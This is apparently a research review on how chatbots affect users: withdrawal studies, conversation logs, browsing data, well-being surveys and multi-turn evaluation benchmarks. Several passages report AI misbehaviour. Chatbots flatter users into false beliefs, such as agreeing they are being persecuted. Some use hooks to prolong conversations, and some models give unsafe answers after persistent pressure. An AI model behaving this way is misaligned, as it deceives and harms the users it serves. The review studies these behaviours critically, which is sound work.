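In a small diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without language models for four working days and write an entry whenever they wanted to use one. Participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and found it tiresome to think up search terms. Some turned to other people and found them more helpful than the chatbot. But they had been reluctant to ask, and one feared being seen as a "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions she could easily look up. That reluctance could help explain how chatbots replace other people as a source of help, even when those people are nearby.

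All ten participants said that language models had hindered their skills. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug", and a student said she would have refused to take part if she had had a coding assignment that week. Oh and colleagues nevertheless think the difficulties arose because people had reorganised their work around the tool, rather than because they had lost skill. One participant's comparison fits that interpretation: he or she likened working without a language model to living without a dishwasher, and people who dislike washing up by hand can usually still do it. The study didn't test what anyone could do unaided, so it can't settle which interpretation is right. It also can't show how common these experiences are, because it selected people for their dependence on language models.

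Italy provided a much larger withdrawal when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change over the same days in Austria, France and Spain:

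(Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

This removes anything that affected all four countries alike. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down.

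*Beyond Code* (2025) examines the same ban and finds that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The studies used different data and measures, and neither observed who had actually stopped using the chatbot. Italians could get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. They could also legally use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types.

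Nobody knows who switched from ChatGPT to Copilot during Italy's ban. If everyone had obeyed the ban and switched, it would have come close to testing the chat form by comparing a chatbot with autocomplete. ChatGPT was also only about four months old, so even its earliest users had had little time to lose a skill. The ban therefore provides some evidence about coding with an early chatbot, but almost none about dependence or deskilling after years of use.

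### Grief for a changed chatbot

Companies also take chatbots away, or alter them so much that users feel they have lost someone. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit forum posts from around the time Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 and the launch in August 2025 of GPT-5, which many users found colder than the model it replaced. Within 30 days of each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

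Because the change was sudden, the updates probably caused the reaction. It's much harder to say how many users were seriously distressed, since people who are upset have more reason to post, and the researchers counted words without assessing anyone clinically. De Freitas suspects that forum users react more strongly than average, perhaps because some have fewer friends offline, and that the apps' design contributes.

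In both cases users could still type the same messages at the same hours and get an answer in the same chat window, but the answers had changed, so this is an effect of the content. If people had been attached mainly to being answered, the colder chatbot should have satisfied them better than it did. The chat form may still have been necessary for the attachment to develop.

Protest at the loss of a chatbot doesn't by itself show a worrying dependence on it, because much of the protest was about other things. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 of the campaign's posts and finds signs of attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other users complained that they had built their working methods around GPT-4o and that its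 removal without notice hurt their business. In a larger set of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counts 8,548 about people's experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Some comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) are simply complaints that the new model reasoned worse.

The loss was more complete in China. In July 2026 at least two large platforms deleted the human-like characters their users had created, on the day new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), the journalist 姜 (2026) spoke to about a dozen people who had lost an AI partner. One of them, Cheng Yu, runs a hotpot restaurant and used to message her AI partner, Ai Rui, when she finished work, often at almost one in the morning. She has told nobody about the relationship,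 and at night she now rereads their old conversations until she falls asleep.

Cheng Yu's grief is good evidence that she was attached to Ai Rui. It is weaker evidence of dependence, because it doesn't show whether she would have found it hard to cut down. People also grieve for their dogs, and few would conclude that they should never have had one. Given her hours, the chatbot may not have displaced anyone. To find out, a researcher would need to know whom she talked to before she had an AI partner, and whether she has gone back to them since.

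Chatbots can also displace time with other people without users feeling such grief when they lose access. The people in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. When they lost it, their emotional state barely changed, but they saw more of other people. A study that measured only distress would have missed this effect on their social lives.

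## Records and surveys of everyday use

Many people who use chatbots leave records, though most will never volunteer for a trial that requires giving one up for two weeks. Companies store their conversations, market researchers log the websites they visit, and survey firms ask them how they are doing. These sources cover far more people than any trial, including people with habits that no researcher would assign in a trial.

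Records and surveys of everyday use don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. If a man goes over each bad day at work with a chatbot, the log contains the whole conversation, but not the fact that he stopped calling his brother, or whether he would have stopped anyway. Surveys do measure outcomes, but only those that followed from the choices people actually made.

### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

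Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to classify more than three million ChatGPT conversations so no human had to read them. The model checked, for example, whether a user sought support or expressed affection, and whether ChatGPT used a pet name. The researchers concentrated on "power users", people who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day in late 2024.

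Emotional use was unusual even among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. Most of them showed any given emotional sign in almost none of their conversations, often fewer than 1%. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would hide almost completely.

Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for up to three months. For most of those with enough days of use to show a trend, the share of emotional conversations fell or stayed level, while for a small group it rose. If chatting steadily drew people into emotional conversations, we might expect the share to rise for more of them. But people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, which may also have been unusually emotional, so for some the share would have fallen afterwards anyway.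 The researchers couldn't tell whether the increases came from the chatbot's behaviour or from events in people's lives, such as a bereavement.

In a separate set of 398,707 conversations from these logs, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. People chose whether to speak, so much of this gap probably reflects who likes to talk aloud to a chatbot, and about what, rather than an effect of voice itself. In the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned people to voice or text, ChatGPT's own messages showed emotional signs more often in text than in either voice version. The trial used specially adjusted voices, so the two comparisons don't match exactly.

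### Handing judgement to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. It estimates how often a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did next. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from none to severe.

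Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

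At rates this low, small grading errors matter a lot. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would add about 750 false cases. Sharma and colleagues checked the grader against human ratings and found that over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human's, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a loose check. The screening step also discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the estimate. The researchers present their figures as a broad picture, not as precise rates.

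Flattery was the most common route to false beliefs. For example, users said they were being watched or persecuted, and Claude told them they were right. If this harms users, the harm comes from the content of the replies, which a grader can detect and did detect here. The most common risk to people's actions is harder to classify. Users asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating, apparently sent its answer, and came back for the next line, sometimes for more than fifty exchanges. Each message might be kind and well written, but some users later regretted sending them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

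Here the chat form may well contribute, because the user can report each reply from her date and get a new line to match. A book of model love letters can't do that, although a friend could. The researchers found signs that users had done something they regretted in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to tell it that a message went badly. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and nobody knows how many of these users would have sent something worse without the chatbot.

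Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Two new Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase continued over several months, so their release can't be the whole explanation. A shift towards riskier topics can't be the whole explanation either, because the rate also increased within those topics.

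A change in what people rate could still explain a lot. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, the worrying share rises from 5% to 8.3% (5 of 60), even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed. The researchers mention this possibility, along with the chance that people have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles.

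Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even where the transcript suggested that they had adopted a false belief. They did so much less often where they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. A developer who relies on ratings will therefore learn about harms that users notice, but may get good ratings for conversations that harm users without their noticing.

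These logs contain little about deskilling, partly because Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. They give navigating by the stars as an example of a skill whose loss doesn't count. A pupil who got two hundred correct homework answers from a chatbot would probably not appear in their figures.

### Searches, links and other websites

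Unlike conversation logs, browsing records show where people go online after using a chatbot. This matters for habits of knowing because someone who never opens another site has few ways to check an answer.

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied an American panel whose members let a company record their browsing. They followed 4,394 people who began using chatbots regularly between August 2023 and January 2024, and compared them with people who hadn't yet begun. After starting, people visited a larger number of different websites each week for most of the twelve weeks studied. Their use of search engines rose briefly and then drifted down, although those estimates are noisy.

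Critics who think a finished answer stops people from looking further would predict roughly the opposite. But people may start using a chatbot because they have something complicated to do, such as planning a move abroad, which would send them to more websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues raise this explanation and don't claim that chatbots caused the change.

They also had more detailed records from 226 Chrome users. In browsing sessions with a chatbot but no search engine, people visited about six different sites, compared with about 17 when they used only search and 21 when they used both. When the researchers compared sessions by the same person and adjusted for session length, the chatbot-only sessions no longer differed significantly from the search-only ones. The adjustment for length is itself questionable, because a chatbot's quick answer may be why a session was short.

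In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used newer American records, from October 2024 to July 2025, to count how often people followed a link out of ChatGPT. People followed a link in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

Gholami and colleagues counted visits to any outside website and found that people made one within five minutes of 70% of chatbot prompts and 64% of searches. That count includes visits by people who had finished with the chatbot and gone to check their email. The much lower figure of 5.4% includes only visits that the browser recorded as coming from ChatGPT, so it misses someone who reads an answer about a medicine and then types in a hospital's web address. As a measure of how often people check answers,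 70% is surely too high and 5.4% may be too low.

People also follow links for reasons other than checking. A person who clicks on a Google result is often getting an answer for the first time, whereas a ChatGPT user already has one. Many ChatGPT sessions, such as those spent on a birthday poem, leave nothing to look up. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people typed, so they used the other sites open at around the same time as a rough guide to the task. Accounting for this barely changed the gap in link-following between ChatGPT and Google. People followed links from ChatGPT most often when they were also browsing sites for programmers (13.6% of sessions) or academic research (12.9%), and much less often when they were browsing reference sites. Perhaps programmers and academics check more because their mistakes have worse consequences, or perhaps they just need the linked document.

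The newer records also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about search. Among 1,008 households that took up ChatGPT, weekly searches rose by about 9 in the first month, from around 35. After 20 to 30 weeks, they were about 14 lower than they would otherwise have been. Whether a study found that chatbots add to search or replace it would therefore depend on how long it ran. But households chose when to start using ChatGPT, so even the later fall could have another cause.

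Shi and colleagues studied a change whose timing users didn't choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT's web search without an account. They compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini. Ordinary searches didn't change detectably on average, but they fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%, among households that had searched less to begin with.

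That last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. In the same households, ChatGPT use rose by only 0.11 sessions a week, or one extra session every nine weeks, so each extra session would have to replace about 34 searches to explain the whole fall. People may have started using their existing sessions differently, which a count of sessions would not show. Otherwise, something besides ChatGPT probably contributed to the fall.

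### Citations and public questions

Researchers' reference lists are evidence of what they find and use. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares researchers' citations before and after they adopted language models with those of researchers who didn't. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited newer and less well-known work.

This counts against Ghosh and colleagues' worry that a chatbot's single answer steers everyone towards the popular view. It isn't conclusive, because a researcher who moves into an unfamiliar subject might start both using a chatbot and citing different work. A citation also doesn't prove that the researcher read the work. And people who write research papers are better placed than most to notice a poor suggestion.

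Chatbots may also affect people who don't use them. Gholami and colleagues cite two studies that found activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell after the release of ChatGPT. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else can find the answer later. If chatbots caused the decline, it is a small example of Postman's claim that a new technology changes the whole environment it enters. But the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it, and a tool that completed code without any conversation could have drawn away many of the same questions.

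### Companion chatbots and well-being

Researchers have to ask people about outcomes such as loneliness. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Participants rated their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and sense of belonging, and 237 also shared their chats.

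Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot using words such as "friend" or "partner". A survey that records only one main purpose per person will therefore miss a lot of companionship. Results also depend on who is surveyed. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 31% of respondents considered their chatbot a friend, but the survey included only people who already used AI for social or emotional purposes.

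People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others who used it with similar intensity (regression coefficient −0.48). The same was true when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use from people's descriptions (−0.32) or their chats (−0.27). Intensity by itself was associated with higher well-being, at least in the survey answers. This may be partly because the intensity scale measures pride in using chatbots as well as time spent, and cheerful people may give higher answers to every question.

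The size of the link depends on what the researchers adjust for. In a model that adjusted for the number of close friends and relatives people had, but not for how intensively they used chatbots, the coefficient for companionship was −0.22. People with fewer close ties were also more likely to use chatbots for companionship, as we would expect if some of them were lonely before they started.

The link with well-being was more negative among companionship users who disclosed more about themselves, but only on one of the two measures that could test this. Of the conversations with the most disclosure, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. People who are distressed or suicidal have more to disclose and would have lower well-being with or without a chatbot. The survey asked each person only once, so it can't show that anyone's feelings changed, although Stanford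 University (2026) announced that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse".

### Whether loneliness comes first

A panel study can do better by asking the same people again. Let X be a person's chatbot use and W her well-being, with 1 for the first survey and 2 for the next. Leaving out other adjustments, researchers can estimate two equations:

- W2 = a·W1 + b·X1 + error
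- X2 = c·X1 + d·W1 + error

If chatbot use lowers well-being, b should be negative. If unhappy people turn to chatbots, d should be negative. Both can be true at once, since unhappy people could turn to chatbots and become unhappier as a result.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for earlier well-being and current use, they found no significant direct link between earlier use and later well-being. The estimates were only −0.03 or −0.04 for how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed to them.

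The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being. This claim rests on an indirect effect. People who used chatbots more in the first survey tended to use them more in the second, when heavier users had lower well-being. Multiplying these two links gives an effect of −0.02 or −0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically significant but tiny.

The second link in that chain compares two answers from the same survey, so the year's delay doesn't help to interpret it. A woman whose marriage broke up in the spring might be both unhappier and using chatbots more by the summer. The finding on displacement has the same problem. People who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time in person only in the second survey, so they can't tell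 whether it had fallen since the first.

Their main models also omit d, the effect of earlier well-being on later use, so they don't test whether loneliness comes first. That remains possible, because the randomised trials suggest that a few weeks of assigned use changes loneliness little. But the trials didn't test a year of chosen use, and this panel can't establish its effect on loneliness.

It is also unclear how well the 439 represent the rest. People with lower well-being and lighter use were more likely to answer the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for people who dropped out for reasons nobody measured.

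The panel gives better evidence on whether people stop using the chatbots. About a quarter of those who answered again (108 of 439) had stopped. People who had mainly wanted companionship were no more likely than others to have continued, though intensive users were. These results are mildly reassuring about dependence, but among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people evidently started using the chatbots for entertainment and came to use them for companionship, which fits the critics' view that repeated conversation can create a relationship the user wasn't looking for.

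### Dependence in scales and in people's own words

A more basic problem with surveys of dependence is that their questions may not measure it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them, and 74 said yes. All the participants then responded to statements from existing scales of AI dependence, and even the 74 mostly disagreed with them. When asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access, both groups typically chose the strongest disagreement.

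The participants said they used chatbots constantly and for everything, to save time and to do thinking they would once have done themselves. A programmer said their coding skills had begun to atrophy, and another participant felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Only five of the 74 gave reasons to do with companionship, such as talking to a favourite character.

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence and problematic use with two of the scales that Milton and colleagues drew on. A participant who could no longer write an email without ChatGPT, but felt no affection for it, might score low on both. We can therefore infer little about this kind of reliance from the lack of any difference between voice and text in that trial.

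The scales can still show which of two groups is more dependent, but anyone who uses them to count dependent people will count too few. People who felt more dependent tended to disagree less with several of the statements, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. These are the statements that worked best, since Milton and colleagues concentrated on those that separated the groups.

People can also call themselves dependent when they don't have a problem. Many drivers would say they depend on their phone's map, but few need help. Someone who uses a chatbot several times a day to save time may find it easy to stop. Milton and colleagues cite a warning by Ciudad-Fernández and others that borrowing symptoms from drug addiction risks treating ordinary heavy use as an illness. It would be more useful to ask whether someone has tried and failed to cut down, and which people or activities they have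 given up.

The young people who felt dependent used chatbots more often than the others, but not for significantly longer at a time. This suggests that some safeguards may rely on the wrong sign. ChatGPT, for example, reminds teenagers to take a break after a long session, but someone who asks it forty short questions a day would rarely see that reminder.

### Form and content in ordinary records

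Even with good measurements and no earlier differences between users and non-users, researchers would only learn the effect of having access to a chatbot, which mixes the effects of form and content. In the browsing records, ChatGPT users got both a conversation and a ready-made answer, whereas Google users mostly got neither. Comparing different chatbots doesn't help much either. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a survey and interview study of heavy users, Replika users viewed AI more favourably than ChatGPT users, who were more cautious. Both groups were chatting, but they differed as people and their chatbots wrote different things.

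Google's AI-written summaries come closer to a useful comparison, because they put a finished answer on an ordinary page. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited about two more sites in browsing sessions where such a summary appeared, even after adjusting for the person and the length of the session. The summaries may not be the cause, since Google tends to show them for complicated queries, which may lead people to visit more sites anyway. If they are the cause, the result would suggest that a ready-made answer doesn't by itself stop people from exploring.

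A company could provide a much better test, without a laboratory experiment, by adding a box for follow-up questions to an existing AI summary in some regions a few months before others. The model and the first answer would stay the same. Browsing records from before and after would show whether people opened fewer sources once they could reply. This wouldn't isolate the chat form completely, because the follow-up answers would add new text. But users wouldn't have chosen when they got the box, and everyone would start from the same answer.

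## Evaluations that run longer conversations with the model

Companies can study records of everyday use only after people have used a chatbot. To find problems before release, testers can have a program play the user over many turns of conversation. Researchers have made these tests longer and more realistic, and developers now publish results from some of them.

### A multi-turn test, step by step

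Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe AnthroBench, a test for behaviour that makes a chatbot seem human. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. They listed 14 behaviours, such as expressing empathy, claiming to have feelings and claiming to have a body. The test then runs as follows:

1. The researchers write 120 casual questions, such as what the chatbot liked doing as a child. A language model adapts each one to eight situations involving friendship, life coaching, careers or everyday planning, which makes 960 opening messages.
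2. Another language model plays the user. It gets the situation, the opening message and instructions on tone and length, and it doesn't try to trick the chatbot.
3. The two models talk until each has sent five messages. This produces 4,800 replies from every chatbot tested.
4. Three graders from different model families look for each behaviour in each reply. They judge everything three times, and a behaviour counts as present if two of the three graders usually find it. (A simple program counts the uses of "I".)
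5. The score is the share of replies that contain each behaviour. The researchers also record the turn in which it first appeared.

The four models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024, behaved much alike. They mostly built rapport with the user, for example by validating feelings, and often used "I". For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply, so a test of opening replies alone would have missed those appearances.

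This doesn't show that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation goes on. Suppose a behaviour has the same 10% chance of appearing in every reply. It would first appear after the opening reply in 76% of the five-turn conversations that contain it, because four of the five chances come later. Another result is better evidence of a build-up. Human-like behaviour was more likely in a reply when the previous reply also contained it. But some topics may invite such behaviour throughout a conversation, which could also explain this result. The behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship.

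Ibrahim and colleagues also checked their measure with human participants, which few such tests do. They had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini instructed to show either many or few of the 14 behaviours. Participants rated the version showing many behaviours 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the version showing few 3.25. The score therefore tracks something that users notice. But the study compared two extremes, so it can't show whether a small difference in score matters, and it didn't measure whether anyone became attached or dependent.

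### Design rules and real messages

A simulated user may not write as people do. *EUDAIMONIA* avoids part of this problem by using messages that people sent to ChatGPT. It tests models against a design code with three principles: a chatbot should be clear that it isn't human, should protect relationships between people, and shouldn't keep users talking for longer than is good for them. The code draws on sessions with more than 30 psychologists, advice from safety staff at AI companies, and earlier research.

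Nine of the code's requirements can be checked in a single reply. They prohibit, among other things, inventing a personal life, claiming emotions, flattering users, offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company, and using hooks to prolong the conversation. A chatbot must also say that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a person. The benchmark leaves out the code's rules about notifications and time limits because they concern the product rather than the chatbot's words.

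The main test has 969 opening messages. The researchers took 322 directly from real conversations and had language models rewrite the other 647 to make violations more likely. They paired each message only with requirements that an older model had violated when answering it, which gave 3,147 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded a single reply to each message from each new model. Since the researchers chose the messages to provoke violations, a failure rate of 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of ordinary replies violate a requirement.

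The multi-turn extension uses 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one was not. The model under test writes its own reply at each turn, but ChatGPT's earlier replies stay in the conversation. It fails a check if any of its replies breaks the requirement. These are the results for the four models released in September 2026:

| Model | Opening checks failed | Multi-turn checks failed | Conversations with any failure |
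|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% | 78.6% |

All four models do worse over several turns, but the longer test gives them more chances to fail each check and uses conversations chosen because ChatGPT had gone wrong in them. The rankings are more informative because they show that opening replies can be a poor guide to later ones. These four models keep the same order, but Claude Opus 4.6 drops from sixth on opening messages to 14th of 16 in longer conversations, where it flattered users and used artificially casual speech much more often.

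Because the extension keeps ChatGPT's old replies in place, it can't show where a model's own replies would have taken the conversation. In a smaller experiment, three older models continued 270 conversations with a simulated user. Of the checks they passed in their opening reply, they failed 45.9% within the next three replies. Where they had failed at the start, they failed again 82.4% of the time. A good first reply is therefore only weak evidence that later ones will be good, though a bad one is a useful warning.

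### Users who keep pushing

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found the same with dangerous requests. They tested three open-weight models against a simulated user who kept pressing after being refused. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request, but only 15% to 44% were safe by the 51st reply. They used only two requests and one automatic grader, and few people push that hard. Still, the decline continued far beyond the five turns at which many tests stop.

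Attachment can build up in a similar way, as a user asks for slightly more closeness each time. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with four invented users, such as Ray, a recently widowed 58-year-old who opens with small talk. In some conversations Ray treats the chatbot more and more as a person, grows fond of it and leaves decisions to it, even when it resists. In the control conversations he does none of this. The comparison shows how much a user's escalation changes the chatbot's behaviour over at most 12 turns.

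Full escalation significantly raised the main grader's scores for encouraging attachment in six of the eight models. The other two were both Claude models, which looks suspicious because Claude Sonnet 4 was the main grader and also played the user. But a second grader, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost exactly the same order.

The graders agreed much less about the size of the problem. Claude gave the best possible score to 52.4% of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave it to 8.9%. The worst model scored 7.1 times as high as the best with one grader and 2.4 times as high with the other. In 10 of 24 comparisons between an escalating user and the control, the graders disagreed about whether escalation had made a significant difference. A developer could therefore pass or fail the same model by changing the grader.

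They also agreed poorly on whether a chatbot was taking part in a loop of repeated reassurance (their scores for individual turns correlated at 0.48), so a longer test isn't enough to determine how much reassurance is too much.

### Scoring the path of a conversation

Many tests run a conversation but grade only its last message. Morrin and colleagues argue that mental-health tests should grade the whole conversation. Suppose two chatbots both end by urging a frightened user to see a doctor, but one does so in its second message and the other only after agreeing eight times that his neighbours are spying on him. A test that graded only the last message would give both the same grade.

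Morrin and colleagues recommend reporting when the first warning sign appears, whether the chatbot corrects itself when challenged, and how long it maintains a safety measure such as suggesting professional help. The existing benchmark Psychosis-bench does some of this over 12 turns, tracking how far a chatbot confirms a delusion or assists with harm. Harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so Morrin and colleagues also want researchers to calibrate short tests against much longer conversations.

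An average over all replies can also hide how failures are spread across conversations. OpenAI's score of 96.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant on emotional reliance is one such average. If failures occurred at random, 53% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one (1 − 0.963^20). For the model's predecessor, which scored 99.5%, the figure would be 10%. If the failures were instead concentrated in a few conversations, the average would be the same, but far fewer users would encounter any failures, and those who did would encounter many.

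### What developers report about emotional reliance

OpenAI has published a series of these scores since October 2025, when its new test recorded the large improvement in GPT-5 described earlier. Around then it also published a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues report that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable. They also describe results that Anthropic published in December 2025 for conversations on the same topics, apparently 15 turns long. Anthropic gave overall rates, which don't show whether the replies got worse towards the end.

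OpenAI applies stricter rules on emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test for these rules, which contains difficult cases from real use. Astra's training also discourages it from presenting itself to teenagers as a substitute for relationships with people.

Whether a new model appears to have improved can depend on the choice of test prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the voice model GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor. On invented prompts, the share of acceptable replies about emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91. On prompts from real users, it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a change that was not statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model.

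None of these scores measures how often users get a bad reply. OpenAI describes its offline tests as close to a worst case and uses separate measurements of live traffic to estimate how common problems are. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance in the offline tests, but live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

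A score also depends on what the developer's policy prohibits. In October 2025 OpenAI published an example of an improved reply to a user who would rather talk to ChatGPT than to people. The reply encouraged the user to keep up human contact, but a writer at Platformer noticed that it ended by asking what made conversations with ChatGPT feel easier or better. OpenAI evidently considered this a good reply, though a grader using the *EUDAIMONIA* rule against hooks might well fail it.

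### What a longer transcript leaves out

Longer tests can detect one way the chat form does harm, by changing what the model writes. To measure this more directly than existing benchmarks do, a tester could have a simulated user discuss a problem with a model for twenty turns, then ask the same model to write a page of advice on that problem, and have a grader score both. If the chat contained more flattery or worse advice, the back-and-forth would be the cause.

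No matter how many turns it ran, the test would miss any harm the chat does when its words are as good as the page's, because the test lacks the necessary information about the user.

Evaluations with simulated users can't measure displacement either, for a similar reason. The man who goes over his bad days with a chatbot stopped calling his brother, but a simulated user has no relationships outside the conversation. Its transcript might include a line about not needing other people any more, but only because a researcher asked for it, as in *CoMPASS*, or because the model playing the user had learned that people in such stories say this.

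Researchers can simulate users' lives outside the chat, but they then have to invent the chat's effects on those lives. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulates ten classrooms of students who consult a chatbot. After each exchange, a language model updated the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. Students with an overly affirming chatbot ended up less self-reliant and more dependent in all ten classrooms. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because assumptions about dependence built into the same model determined the result each time. Tamai and Dan say that their figures do not measure effects on people. Researchers might use such a simulation to decide what to look for in a real classroom.

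### Text scores as a stand-in for people

Defenders of these tests reasonably reply that trials on people are slow and expensive, while a developer may release several models in a year. Once a trial has shown that some behaviour harms people, a grader can count that behaviour in every new model within hours. Doctors similarly treat high blood pressure without waiting for a stroke.

In an invented example, researchers run a trial with two chatbots. One flatters users in 60% of its replies, and its users average 30 on a scale of dependence. The other flatters them in 10%, and its users average 20. If the relationship is a straight line, each extra percentage point of flattery adds 0.2 points of dependence:

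predicted dependence = 18 + 0.2 × (percentage of flattering replies)

We can then predict, without another trial, that a new model that flatters in 35% of its replies would produce an average of 25.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* applies a version of this idea on a large scale, turning research findings and expert judgements into 809 rules about behaviour. For example, it counts guiding a student towards her own solution as beneficial and doing the task for her without any teaching as harmful. That fits the Turkish experiment in which pupils with a plain chatbot learned less than pupils without AI. Across 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each, ten models showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. Outside experts mostly agreed with the grader about whether a behaviour had occurred, but this doesn't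 show how much the behaviour affects people. The researchers accept that they still need to connect these behaviours to human outcomes.

A proxy of this kind can fail if researchers have validated it against the wrong outcome. AnthroBench predicts how human a chatbot seems, but it may not predict dependence, even if people who see a chatbot as human are more likely to become dependent on it. If behaviour correlates at 0.4 with perceived human-likeness, and perceived human-likeness correlates at 0.4 with dependence, the correlation between behaviour and dependence could be anything from −0.68 to 1, so researchers have to measure it directly.

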